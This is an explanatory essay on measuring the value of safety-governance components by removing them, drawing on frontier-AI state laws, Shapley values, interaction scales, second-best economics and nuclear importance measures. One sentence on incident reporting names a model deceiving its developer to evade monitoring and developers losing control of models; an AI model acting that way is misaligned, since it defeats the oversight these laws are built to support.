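# Testing which parts of a safety governance mechanism matter by removing them

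## What does it mean to ablate a governance mechanism?

A governance mechanism is a set of rules and checks meant to make an organisation or technical system behave safely. Banks, chemical plants and nuclear operators have worked under such mechanisms for decades. Since 2025, US states have begun to write them for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A mechanism nearly always has several separable parts, called components, such as an audit, a duty to publish, a signature before release, and a record of who did what. Ablating a component means removing or disabling it to measure what it contributes.

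Every component of a governance mechanism takes money and staff time, so people who have to defend the mechanism, or want to trim it, would like to know which parts are worth keeping. If the audits stop and nothing gets worse, whether they were a waste depends on how the tester removed them and what counted as "worse".

The method is much older than its use on rules. Physiologists in the nineteenth century cut out parts of animals' brains and watched which abilities disappeared, and neurologists reasoned the same way from patients with strokes and head wounds. Machine-learning researchers took over the word and the logic: they switch off one part of a model, run it again and compare. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for beginning researchers, lists ablations among the experiments that would convince a sceptical reviewer. For neural networks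 Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the importance of a component A to a model M as

Δ(M, A) = P(M∖A) − P(M)

where P(M) is the full model's error on some task and P(M∖A) is its error with A disabled. A large Δ means that the model relies heavily on A.

Neural networks are well suited to ablation because a researcher can hold every other part fixed and rerun the same inputs as often as necessary. Nobody can rerun a company's year without the auditor, and people in a company notice when a check is removed and change what they do.

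### What three state laws contain

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a package of duties for frontier developers. The table lists the main ones from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315.

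| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with later dates for some duties |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
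| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from January 1, 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from the developer's internal use of its models | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |

All three laws apply to developers whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The framework and audit duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law is the only one already in force. The National Law Review gives the same starting date as the table.

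The framework is a public document in which the developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers choose their own thresholds and mitigations, and the state then enforces the framework they wrote. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

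Incident reports cover a short list of grave events, such as a developer losing control of a model, resulting in death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois give developers one-fifth as much time to file these reports as California does. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

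California's whistleblower chapter covers employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. Employers may not punish these employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, or use contracts to stop them from reporting. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The RAISE Act has no equivalent, though it doesn't change duties under other laws. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a section close to California's. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists whistleblower protection among the contents of the signed law. Those protections start in January 2027, a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

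Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Each year a large developer must hire a third party to examine its compliance with the framework and transparency duties. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer may pay the auditor a fee that does not depend on the result.

Each row of the table combines several components. In the Illinois audit, for example, the lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days, and keeps an unredacted one for as long as it deploys the model and five years after that. Removing the audit removes the signature, the publication and the record together, and any of those losses could cause a later change in outcomes. A tester therefore has to define the component before removing it, and can't rely on a statute's headings to do so.

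The laws of California and New York contain a severability clause, under which the remaining provisions stay in force if a court strikes one down. The provisions are legally separable, but they may depend on each other in practice. An Illinois auditor with no framework to check would have little to audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists logs among the technical information that auditors could draw on, and the logging system among the things to audit. Removing the log would leave the audit formally in place but weaken it.

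### Leaving one out and adding one in

A smaller package makes the comparisons easier to follow. Imagine a developer with four components:

- an audit, which an outside firm carries out once a year;
- a log, which records automatically who changed the model or its safeguards, and when;
- a sign-off, in which a named executive approves each release;
- a disclosure, which the company publishes with each release, of the risks it assessed and what it found.

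Each of the four has a counterpart in the state laws, though the log's is only loosely similar. California and New York require developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but don't require them to record events as they happen.

Write H for the harm to expect over a year, with the components in place shown in brackets. A leave-one-out test compares the full mechanism with the mechanism minus one component. For the log, the result is

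H(audit, sign-off, disclosure) − H(audit, log, sign-off, disclosure)

and a positive number means that harm rises when the log goes. An add-one-in test begins at the other end, with no mechanism or a bare one, and adds a single component:

H(nothing) − H(log)

A positive number here too means that the log reduces harm. The two tests differ in which other components are in place when the log's effect is measured, not in whether someone is adding or removing it. Illinois legislators added an audit to a set of duties taken largely from California and New York. The value of that audit is still a leave-one-out quantity, because it is the harm under the package without the audit minus the harm under the package with it. A legislature that passed only an audit duty would learn the add-one-in value. There is no reason to expect the two values to match unless the audit has the same effect whatever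 other duties are in place, and components often interact.

Only one of the three state laws imposes an audit duty, but comparing the states would not cleanly test the effect of that duty because the same few companies fall under all three laws.

### Deleting, hollowing out and diluting

Suppose the company wants to know how much difference its sign-off makes. It can delete the step, so that releases go ahead without a signature. It can replace the step with an inert version, in which the form still circulates but the executive signs without reading the file. Or it can weaken the step by having the executive read the file for only one release in four.

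The inert version does for a sign-off roughly what a sugar pill does for a drug. It separates the content of the step from its outward form, and the full effect of deletion splits accordingly:

H(deleted) − H(full) = [H(deleted) − H(inert)] + [H(inert) − H(full)]

The difference between the inert and full versions is what the reading contributes. The difference between the deleted and inert versions is what the form contributes when nobody reads, which can be positive or negative. Engineers who believe that an executive will study their safety case may prepare it more carefully, so even an empty signature can do some good. But people further down the line may also take the signature to mean that somebody has checked, and check less themselves. If that harm outweighs the benefit, an empty signature is worse than none, and a tester who keeps the signature but removes the reading will report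 a higher value for the sign-off than a tester who removes both, even though both measured correctly.

Ablating part of a neural network raises the same problem, and Li and Janson have measured it. Researchers ablate a component by replacing the value it would have computed with another, such as zero, its average, or the value it takes on an unrelated input. According to Li and Janson, the replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes the information that the component carried, and it may also "spoof" the rest of the network by feeding it something false or incoherent. To limit spoofing, they searched for the constant value that hurt performance least. They tested it on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences that the model had to complete with the right one of two names. For the median component, the loss with this constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros, 17.7% of the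 loss with values from other inputs, and 33.0% of the loss with averages. A typical component therefore looked about nine times as important with zeros as with the least harmful constant. All these replacements remove the component's information equally, so Li and Janson attribute the excess loss to spoofing.

An unread signature is a spoof in this sense. The nearest governance counterpart to Li and Janson's remedy would be to abolish the sign-off openly and give everyone time to work out how to do without it. The parallel is loose because Li and Janson keep the rest of the network unchanged, while staff who reorganise their work change the rest of the mechanism. The harm a deletion causes in a company therefore depends on when one looks, since nobody will have taken over the executive's reading in the first week, but somebody may have a year later.

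Reducing a mechanism's dose tests a narrower question than removing it. If the outside firm comes only every second year, the company learns what the more frequent audits added, but it cannot scale up that result to estimate the value of having audits at all. The possibility of an audit might produce most of the benefit, or audits might achieve nothing until they are frequent enough to catch a problem before release. Dose can also vary in ways other than frequency. Illinois allows developers to restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying and to insist that the auditor read documents on the premises, which weakens each audit without making audits less frequent. The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines for incident reports also differ in dose, whereas on audits California and Illinois differ by a deletion. Dose is often the easiest thing for a regulator to vary, since no one has to go without the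 protection entirely.

### Prevention is one job among several

So far the outcome has been harm over a year, which suits a component that prevents harm directly, as when the executive refuses to sign and the release stops. Other components detect existing problems, as audits and whistleblower channels mainly do. Some deter bad behavior, because people who expect an auditor behave better before the auditor arrives. Some assign responsibility, as does a lead auditor's signature or the Illinois requirement that the audit assess how the developer designates and empowers the senior staff in charge of compliance. Others leave evidence that investigators can later use to work out what happened. One component may do several of these things.

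If the company switches off its log for a year and counts harmful releases, the count will probably hardly change, because the log never stopped a release. The log will look useless by this test. But after an incident, nobody will be able to establish who disabled which safeguard, and the company may repeat a mistake it couldn't diagnose.

Measuring only harm can miss some of the value of evidence, although the objection that evidence matters only if it eventually reduces harm, and that the test just needs to run for longer, has some merit. A trial of a few months will not capture a benefit that arrives years later, and people who have been harmed have an interest in knowing who was responsible even if the answer prevents nothing.

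In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature ties incident reports to monitoring and a prompt government response, and describes whistleblower protection as a tool for transparency. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch", with transparency as its means to safety and accountability. Incident reports are filed after an incident, so scoring them on harms prevented in their first year would test them for a purpose that legislators gave them only indirectly.

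Krishnamachari advises researchers to choose one primary measure before the experiment, based on the claim they want to test, and to report a few secondary measures whether or not they are favorable. For a log, a sensible primary measure would be the share of incidents that investigators can reconstruct. Detection needs particular care because the component under test may also supply the data. An audit that finds breaches raises the number of known breaches. Removing the audit lowers that number even if conduct stays the same or gets worse, so the tester needs a count that does not depend on the auditor.

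The choice between deleting a mechanism and hollowing it out matters again for deterrence, which depends on what people believe. If the outside firm secretly stops examining anything but still turns up every year, staff will go on behaving as if it might catch them. Such a trial can show what the auditor's findings contribute, but to measure deterrence as well, the company would have to announce that the audits have stopped.

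## What does removing one component measure when components interact?

A leave-one-out test measures what a component adds to the other components in place at the time of the test. The example of the developer with an audit, a log, a sign-off and a disclosure is small enough to work out in full. The numbers that follow are fictional.

The audit catches 60% of dangerous releases if the auditor has the log to work from, and 10% if not. The executive who signs off catches 50%. If the company's disclosure names that executive, who then reads the file more carefully, the figure rises to 80%. The log and the disclosure catch nothing by themselves. Suppose also that the auditor and the executive make their mistakes independently, so that a miss by one gives no clue about whether the other missed too. If the auditor catches a share a of dangerous releases and the executive a share s, the share that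 gets past both is

H = (1 − a)(1 − s)

and this share will stand for harm. With all four components in place it is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. With none it is 1, so the package as a whole prevents 0.92.

Four components can be present or absent in sixteen combinations. These reduce to nine distinct cases, because a log without an audit changes nothing, and neither does a disclosure without a sign-off.

| Harm | No sign-off | Sign-off, no disclosure | Sign-off and disclosure |
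|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Audit, no log | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Audit and log | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Leave-one-out starts from the full package (bottom right), where harm is 0.08. Harm rises to 0.20 without the audit, 0.18 without the log, 0.40 without the sign-off and 0.20 without the disclosure, so the components' values are 0.12, 0.10, 0.32 and 0.12. Add-one-in starts with no components (top left). Adding only the audit reduces harm by 0.10 and adding only the sign-off reduces it by 0.50, while adding only the log or only the disclosure does not reduce it. The leave-one-out values sum to 0.66 and the add-one-in values to 0.60, both less than the 0.92 that the full package prevents.

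The value of the audit varies widely depending on which other components are present, even though the auditor is equally competent in every case. With the log, the audit prevents 0.60 of harm if there is no sign-off and 0.12 if there is a sign-off with disclosure. Without the log, those figures drop to 0.10 and 0.02.

### Redundancy and complementarity

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, measure the interaction between two causes of disease by comparing their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. The same idea works for two components X and Y of a governance mechanism, with everything else fixed:

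I(X, Y) = [H(Y) − H(X, Y)] − [H(neither) − H(X)]

The first bracket is the harm that X prevents when Y is in place, and the second is the harm that X prevents when Y is absent. The interaction is thus a difference of differences, and swapping X and Y leaves it unchanged. A positive value means complementarity, and a negative value means redundancy. (VanderWeele and Knol's formula has the opposite sign, because they study things that cause harm rather than prevent it.)

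With nothing else in place, the interaction between the audit and the log is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, a strong complementarity. With the log and the disclosure in place, the interaction between the audit and the sign-off is 0.12 − 0.60 = −0.48, an almost equally strong redundancy. Interactions can also depend on what else is present: once the company has a sign-off with disclosure, the interaction between the audit and the log shrinks from 0.50 to 0.10, because the executive already catches most of what a well-informed auditor would find.

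Leave-one-out values add up to more than the total benefit when components are complementary and to less when they are redundant. If the audit and the log were the whole mechanism, they would prevent 0.60 together, but their leave-one-out values would be 0.60 and 0.50, because removing either one loses most or all of the same benefit. If the audit and its log are treated as one check, and the sign-off and its disclosure as another, removing the first reduces the harm prevented by 0.12 and removing the second reduces it by 0.32. These values add up to 0.44, less than half of the 0.92 that the two checks prevent together. The other 0.48 is harm that either check would have stopped alone.

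Geneticists delete genes to find out what they do, and some pairs of genes show an extreme form of redundancy. In a synthetic lethal interaction, *Genetic interaction networks* explains, an organism survives the loss of either gene but dies if it loses both. Similarly, if each of two governance checks caught every dangerous release, leave-one-out would give each a value of zero, but a company that dropped both on that evidence would catch none of them.

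### Sharing out the credit

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each component a share of the total reduction in harm. It is the average amount by which harm falls when that component is added, taken over every possible order of adding the four components one at a time.

There are 24 orders for four components. In 12 of them the log arrives before the audit and contributes nothing on arrival. In four, the audit is already there but the sign-off isn't, and the log contributes 0.50. In two, the audit and the sign-off are there without the disclosure, and the log contributes 0.25. In the remaining six the log comes last and contributes 0.10. The average is

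(12 × 0 + 4 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.10) / 24 = 3.1 / 24 ≈ 0.129

A second route to the same number shows where the credit comes from. Let A, L, S and D equal 1 when the audit, log, sign-off or disclosure is in place and 0 when it is not. Multiplying out the formula for H gives the harm prevented by any combination:

1 − H = 0.10A + 0.50AL + 0.50S + 0.30SD − 0.05AS − 0.25ALS − 0.03ASD − 0.15ALSD

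Each term with several letters is an interaction, which takes effect only when all its components are present. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025), a method for explaining which settings of a learning algorithm matter, describes the Shapley value as splitting each interaction equally among its components. The disclosure, for example, gets half of 0.30, minus a third of 0.03, minus a quarter of 0.15, which is 0.1025.

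| | Leave-one-out | Add-one-in | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.194 |
| Log | 0.10 | 0 | 0.129 |
| Sign-off | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.494 |
| Disclosure | 0.12 | 0 | 0.103 |
| Sum | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The disclosure ties with the audit for second place by leave-one-out but comes last by Shapley value. Leave-one-out measures the log's effect only when the sign-off and disclosure are both present, and together they leave just 0.20 of harm for the log to reduce by improving the audit. It measures the disclosure's effect when the audit and log are both present, which leaves more harm to reduce, 0.40. The Shapley value also counts cases where the other check is missing altogether. In those cases, the log adds 0.50 to the audit's reduction in harm, while the disclosure adds only 0.30 to the sign-off's.

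A company that has all four components and must drop one should use the leave-one-out column and drop the log, because removing it raises harm the least, by 0.10. Removing the disclosure, which has the lowest Shapley value, would raise harm by 0.12. A company that has no mechanism and can fund only one component should use the add-one-in column and start with the sign-off. The Shapley values are useful for other purposes, such as telling a board how much each department contributed to a joint result.

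Wever and colleagues list four requirements that only the Shapley value meets. The shares must add up to the total. Components that contribute equally must get equal shares, and a component that never changes anything must get nothing. If two outcomes are added together, each component's share of the combined outcome must be the sum of its shares in the two. These are reasonable rules for dividing credit, but they don't address what will happen if a component is removed. The Shapley value also averages over orders of adding components that no company would follow, such as buying a log years before hiring anyone to read it.

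The shares also depend on what counts as a single component. If the audit and its log are one component and the sign-off and its disclosure are another, the audit component gets 0.36. When the audit and log are counted separately, their shares total only 0.323. The audit duty would therefore get more credit under a statute that combines an audit and its records under one heading than under a statute that separates them, even for the same conduct and harm.

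Computing Shapley values exactly requires testing every combination of the four components, whereas leave-one-out tests only the full package and the four versions with one component removed. Wever and colleagues evaluate every subset of algorithm settings to capture interactions, and point out that earlier ablation studies switched one setting at a time, in sequence. The number of subsets doubles with each added component, so ten components have 1,024, and testing them all takes a lot of computation even in software. *CONCORD-Rec* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran all 16 combinations of four kinds of input to a recommendation system as a diagnostic, but its main method sampled four subsets per input. Factorial designs, which test such combinations, also have fractional versions that leave some out.

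### Differences and ratios

With its log, the audit removes 60% of the harm whether or not the other check is there: it cuts 1.00 to 0.40 without the sign-off and disclosure, and 0.20 to 0.08 with them. Someone who thinks in percentages would conclude that the audit and the sign-off do not interact. The corresponding measure is a ratio,

R(X, Y) = [H(X, Y) × H(neither)] / [H(X) × H(Y)]

which equals 1 when there is no interaction. Here it is (0.08 × 1) / (0.40 × 0.20) = 1, although the interaction on the difference scale is −0.48. VanderWeele and Knol note that this is bound to happen. If two factors both have an effect, the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on the other. A bare report that two components interact is therefore nearly empty until the scale is known.

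Even the sign of an interaction can depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. VanderWeele and Knol use data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had exposure to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 2.99 percentage points, so the interaction is positive on the difference scale. But the joint risk is about 41 times the baseline, and multiplying the separate risk ratios would give about 52, so the interaction is negative on the ratio scale. The choice of scale would matter if a city could clear asbestos from only some homes. Asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by about six and a smoker's by less than five, so a comparison of ratios would suggest starting with the non-smokers. But starting with the smokers would save more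 lives, because asbestos adds 3.55 percentage points to a smoker's risk and only 0.56 to a non-smoker's.

For the same reason, differences are the better guide for decisions about safeguards. An audit that always removes 60% of harm prevents five times as much harm at a developer with no other check as at one with a sign-off and disclosure, which a regulator with few auditors would want to know. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, also prefer differences for public health, but note that reporting guidelines for medical studies recommend giving both.

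Ratios can, however, make a mechanism much simpler to describe. On the ratio scale the example has just two interactions, between audit and log and between sign-off and disclosure. On the difference scale it has six, including the three-way and four-way terms in the expansion above. Pairwise terms alone would give a badly wrong answer on the difference scale here, although Wever and colleagues found that interactions among a few settings explained most of the improvement in tuning algorithms. Without the three-way and four-way terms, the expansion implies that the package prevents 1.35 of harm, which is more than there was to prevent. It is safer to fit the model on whichever scale keeps it simple and convert the result to differences before deciding anything.

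Some interactions are artefacts of the scale on which the outcome is measured. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether genetic scores for 32 traits had different effects in men and women, using UK Biobank, a large British health database. Of 188 statistically significant interactions, 23% disappeared when they took the logarithm of the trait, and 46% disappeared under at least one of a wider family of transformations. A highly significant interaction for height vanished on the log scale, while the interactions for testosterone, where male and female biology differ in kind, largely remained.

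An interaction remains under any such change of scale if the effect switches direction. Suppose an executive's signature reduces harm when the executive reads the file, but increases harm when nobody reads it, because the signature makes everyone else less careful. The signature and the reading then interact on every scale. Such reversals are the interactions most worth looking for, because they show that a component can increase harm under some combinations of the other components.

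### When both checks miss the same releases

The example assumed that the auditor and the executive make independent mistakes. In a real company, both may rely on test results from the same safety team, and would then probably both miss a flaw that the team overlooked.

Suppose half of all dangerous releases are easy to recognize and half are hard. The auditor, with the log, misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, still 40% overall. The named executive misses none of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, still 20% overall. Within each group, their mistakes are independent. The share that gets past both is now half of 70% × 40%, or 14% instead of 8%.

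In general,

H(both checks) = (1 − a)(1 − s) + c

where c is the covariance of the two checks' misses, a measure of how far they tend to miss the same releases. Here c is 0.06, and it comes straight off the leave-one-out value of each check. The audit's value halves, from 0.12 to 0.06, and the sign-off's drops from 0.32 to 0.26. The ratio measure R rises from 1 to 1.75, since the two checks together let through 75% more than independence would imply. In the worst case the audit misses everything that the executive misses, harm is 0.20 with or without the audit, and the audit is worth nothing beside the sign-off.

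Components can also tend to miss different problems. An auditor with technical training may be best at catching the problems that an executive overlooks. Suppose the overall catch rates are the same as before, but only 0.04 of dangerous releases get past both. The audit now removes 80% of the harm that remains after the sign-off, up from 60% on its own, so the two strengthen each other on the ratio scale. They are still redundant on the difference scale, because the audit prevents 0.16 when added to the sign-off and 0.60 alone.

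A leave-one-out test is still valid in these cases. A company that actually removed its audit and counted the harm would get 0.06 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, without knowing anything about covariance. The error comes from measuring each check separately, multiplying the miss rates and reporting the product as the safety of the whole. Separate trials of the auditor and the executive would produce the same 60% and 80% in every case. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to give both reviewers the same releases and count those that both miss.

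### Second best and complementary practices

Economists faced the problem of judging one part of a system at a time in the 1950s. Welfare economics had derived a list of conditions for an efficient economy, for example that every price should equal the cost of producing one more unit. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one condition cannot be met, it is generally no longer desirable to meet the others, even when that is possible. They called this the theory of the second best. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares it to baking a chocolate cake and finding that there is no chocolate. Baking something else or going to a bakery would be better than following the rest of the recipe.

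*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) gives a numerical example of an economy with three goods that consumers value equally. A tax on any one good distorts what people buy, so removing a tax on the third good always helps if the other goods are untaxed. But if the second good carries a 10% tax that can't be changed, removing any tax of up to 9.6% on the third good makes people worse off, and the best tax on it is 4.6%. If the fixed tax is 100%, removing any tax of up to 61% on the third good does harm. The tax on the third good partly corrects the distortion from the fixed tax, because it stops people from switching too much of their spending away from the second good.

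The developer's mechanism can behave in the same way once its components have costs. Suppose each of the four components has a cost equivalent to 0.03 of harm. The full package then has a total burden of 0.20 (0.08 of remaining harm plus 0.12 of costs), the lowest of any combination. Now suppose the company's systems cannot produce a usable log. Without the log, adding an audit to the other two components prevents only 0.02 of harm, which is less than the audit costs, so the company should drop the audit too. An inspector who checked the company against the full package would mark it down for dropping the audit.

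*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* supports extending a theorem about prices to rules and checks. It separates the theorem's mathematics from its economic interpretation and applies the theorem to the choice of moral and political principles. The theorem requires an objective that depends on several things jointly, as safety does.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that policymakers who don't know how the parts of an economy interact should follow the first-best rule anyway. He reasoned that errors in either direction are equally likely and that each further step away from the rule does more damage than the last, so any departure does more harm than good on average. Lipsey replies that Ng starts from an economy that is perfect except in one place. Real policymakers start among many distortions, where the same reasoning recommends leaving everything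 as it is. Lipsey rejects that conclusion too, because Ng's assumption about growing damage cannot hold everywhere. If it did, a high enough tax on peanuts would reduce the whole community's welfare to zero. This leaves no general presumption in favor of either the first-best rule or the status quo. Second-best theory therefore supports neither of the usual defaults for safety rules, which are to remove a requirement unless someone proves its worth and to keep it unless someone proves it useless. People may have other good reasons for either default, such as the harm an irreversible accident would do.

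Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, approached the matter from the side of complementarity. They wanted to explain why foreign firms that copied single Japanese business practices had so often been disappointed, while some that adopted many at once had done well. They call activities complements if doing more of some raises the return to doing more of the others. For a benefit f and any two sets of components X and Y, this means

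f(X) − f(X and Y's common part) ≤ f(X and Y combined) − f(Y)

so that whatever X adds to the components it shares with Y, it adds at least as much to the whole of Y. When this holds throughout, the gain from adopting everything is at least the sum of the gains from adopting each part alone. Milgrom and Roberts stress that every one of the single gains can be negative while the joint gain is positive.

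Because of this, a developer that improves its mechanism one component at a time can stop too early. With the same cost of 0.03 per component, a developer that starts from nothing will first add the sign-off and then the disclosure, which brings harm down to 0.20. Adding only a log would then not reduce harm at all, and adding only an audit would reduce it by 0.02, which is less than the cost, so the developer stops. Adding both would reduce harm by 0.12 at a cost of 0.06. A second developer that already has all four components finds by leave-one-out that each is worth keeping. Testing one component at a time therefore leads both developers to change nothing, although the first has the worse mechanism.

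Some evidence suggests that real organizations work this way. *Complementarity and Cost Reduction* used a survey and interviews to study 171 car-parts plants in the United States and Canada between 1988 and 1992. Plants with and without programs to involve employees cut their costs by equal amounts, but the factors behind the reductions differed markedly. In plants without such a program, the savings came largely from higher volumes. An average over all the plants would have hidden this difference. But firms choose whether to involve their employees, and those that do may differ in other ways, so the result is consistent with Milgrom and Roberts's theory but does not prove it. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of such research, calls for studies that cover many elements of an organization together instead of a selected few.

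### When leave-one-out is valid

If the company is deciding whether to drop its log and keep everything else, leave-one-out needs no assumption about interactions. The test compares the two options the company is choosing between, so 0.10 is the right answer however the log works. The rest of the mechanism, including how people have adapted to it, must be the same in the test as it will be after the decision. The measured outcome must also cover the log's actual function, and the result should be given as a difference in harm, not just a percentage.

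The audit's effect of 0.12 holds for another developer only if none of the components that differ between the two companies interacts with the audit on the difference scale, or if the interactions cancel out. The audit does interact with the log, so at a developer with no log, the audit's effect would be 0.02.

Knowing the direction of the interactions is enough to bound a component's value. If every pair of components is complementary whatever else is in place, a component's leave-one-out value is the largest it can have in any subset of the package. If every pair is redundant, it is the smallest. Milgrom and Roberts note that complementarity can be checked one pair at a time with everything else fixed, which makes the condition easier to examine. The example mixes both kinds of interaction, so neither bound applies, and the audit's leave-one-out value of 0.12 lies between its minimum of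 0.02 and its maximum of 0.60.

When components interact, leave-one-out results can't reliably be added together to predict the effect of several cuts. Suppose the company drops the audit and the disclosure, each of which adds 0.12 to harm when removed alone. Adding both to the original 0.08 predicts harm of 0.32, but the table gives 0.50, because the sign-off's catch rate falls from 80% to 50% and there is no audit to catch what it misses. If the company drops the audit and the log instead, the same method predicts 0.30, but the true figure is 0.20, because removing the log adds no harm once the audit is gone. To avoid both errors, the company can test the exact set of cuts it has in mind, or make one cut and then test the remaining components again.

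A result of zero needs the most care, because removing a component causes no extra harm if it is useless or if another component fully backs it up. Removing the suspected backup as well can distinguish these cases. If harm rises more when both are removed than when only the backup is removed, the component reduces harm when the backup is missing. In a live company, removing both may be too dangerous to try, and then a zero justifies dropping the component only while its backup stays in place.

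## What have nuclear safety and psychotherapy learned from testing components singly?

Nuclear engineers and psychotherapy researchers have spent decades trying to find out what individual parts of a safety system or treatment contribute. Engineers can't disable a working reactor's cooling system, so they remove it in a computer model. Therapists can usually leave out one step of a treatment safely, so researchers run trials with patients. Both fields have needed much more than tests of single parts.

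### Removing a valve on paper

The engineers' model is a probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that would let it damage the reactor core. They estimate a probability for each failure and add up the contributions from all the combinations to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per year. To remove a valve, an analyst marks it as failed in the model and recalculates the frequency.

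Dividing the new risk by the present risk gives the valve's risk achievement worth, or RAW. Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018), in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*, write it as

RAW = R⁺ / R₀

where R₀ is the present risk and R⁺ is the risk with the part assumed failed. A RAW of 1 means that losing the part changes nothing, and a RAW of 3 means that risk triples. This is a leave-one-out test with the result expressed as a ratio.

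The developer with four components had harm of 0.08 with all of them in place. Removing the audit raises harm to 0.20, so the audit's RAW is 2.5. The RAW is 2.25 for the log, 5 for the sign-off and 2.5 for the disclosure. Removing both the audit and the sign-off lets every dangerous release through and multiplies harm by 12.5. This equals 2.5 × 5 only because the auditor and the executive make independent mistakes. In the variant where they tend to miss the same releases, harm starts at 0.14. Losing the audit then multiplies harm by 1.4 and losing the sign-off multiplies it by 2.9, but losing both multiplies it by 7.1.

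Engineers usually pair RAW with Fussell-Vesely importance, the share of present risk that comes from accident sequences in which the part fails. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, write total risk as a straight line in the part's probability of failure, X:

R = aX + b

Here aX is the risk from combinations that include the part's failure, and b is all other risk. It follows that

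RAW = (a + b) / (aX + b)

Fussell-Vesely = aX / (aX + b)

Suppose the developer's log is down 2% of the time. Harm is 0.08 when the log works and 0.18 when it doesn't, so a is 0.10, b is 0.08 and total harm is 0.082. Removing the log would multiply harm by about 2.2, which is its RAW and the figure a company needs when deciding whether to abolish it. If the company is instead deciding whether to buy a better log, it needs the Fussell-Vesely importance, which shows that even a perfectly reliable log would reduce harm by only 2.4%.

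The slope a is called Birnbaum importance, and it equals the log's leave-one-out value worked out earlier, 0.10. Laitonen and Niemelä, who work for Finland's nuclear regulator, prefer it to RAW because ratios can behave oddly when a system improves. Their example is a water line with one pump, one valve and a length of pipe. The line fails about 1% of the time, and adding a second pump and valve reduces this to about 0.002%. The pipe is unchanged, but its RAW rises from 99 to about 47,000 because the present risk in the denominator has shrunk, while its Birnbaum importance stays at 1.

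Vrbanić and colleagues also show that RAW can't exceed 1 divided by the part's probability of failure, so a part that already fails half the time can never score above 2. An audit that has become a formality would get a low score for the same reason. That score would indicate fairly well what the company would lose by dropping the audit, but it would be a poor guide to what a working audit could do.

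### Which equipment needs special treatment?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposes "special treatment" on much of a plant's equipment, meaning requirements that give extra assurance that the equipment will work. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) lets operators sort their equipment by its significance for safety and exempt the less significant items from many of these requirements. The NRC wanted to cut unnecessary regulatory burden.

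The industry's trade association, NEI (the Nuclear Energy Institute), wrote the guideline for the sorting. A part is a candidate for the significant category if it meets any one of three criteria:

- its Fussell-Vesely importance, summed over the ways it can fail, is above 0.005;
- its own RAW is above 2;
- the RAW of a group of parts that includes it, all failing from a common cause, is above 20.

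NEI's worked example shows why the group criterion is needed. Valve A has a RAW of 1.7 and would be classed as insignificant on that measure alone, because valves B and C can do its job. But if one cause, such as the same maintenance error, stops all three from opening, risk rises 54-fold, so all three count as candidates. Valve A would also qualify on its Fussell-Vesely importance, which is about 0.011. The developer's audit is similar when the executive shares the auditor's blind spots. Its RAW is then 1.4, below the threshold of 2, so a screen of single components would list it as safe to drop.

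After a part ranks low in the screen, analysts assume that it and any identical low-ranked backups all fail, and check that other equipment still performs the safety function. They then make every low-ranked part in the model less reliable at the same time, for example by a factor of three to five, and see whether total risk stays within the NRC's limits. If it doesn't, they may have to tighten the thresholds and sort the parts again. NEI's reason is that the importance measures were calculated part by part, and a change in how some parts perform can alter the importance of others. A panel of plant experts makes the final decision.

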